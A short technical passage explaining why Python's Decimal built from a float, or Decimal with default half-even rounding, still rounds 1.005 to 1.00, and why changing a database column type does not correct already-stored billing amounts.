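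The 1.005 test also catches two incomplete repairs. In Python, `Decimal(1.005)` copies the binary error into the decimal number, so the amount still rounds down. Writing `Decimal("1.005")` avoids that, but Python's default rule for decimals rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit, which gives 1.00.

If the service is already in use, changing the column type won't correct the stored amounts. A discounted charge saved as $1.03 becomes exactly $1.03 in the new column. The developer has to recalculate each charge from the original price and discount, then decide what to do about the bills customers have already paid.
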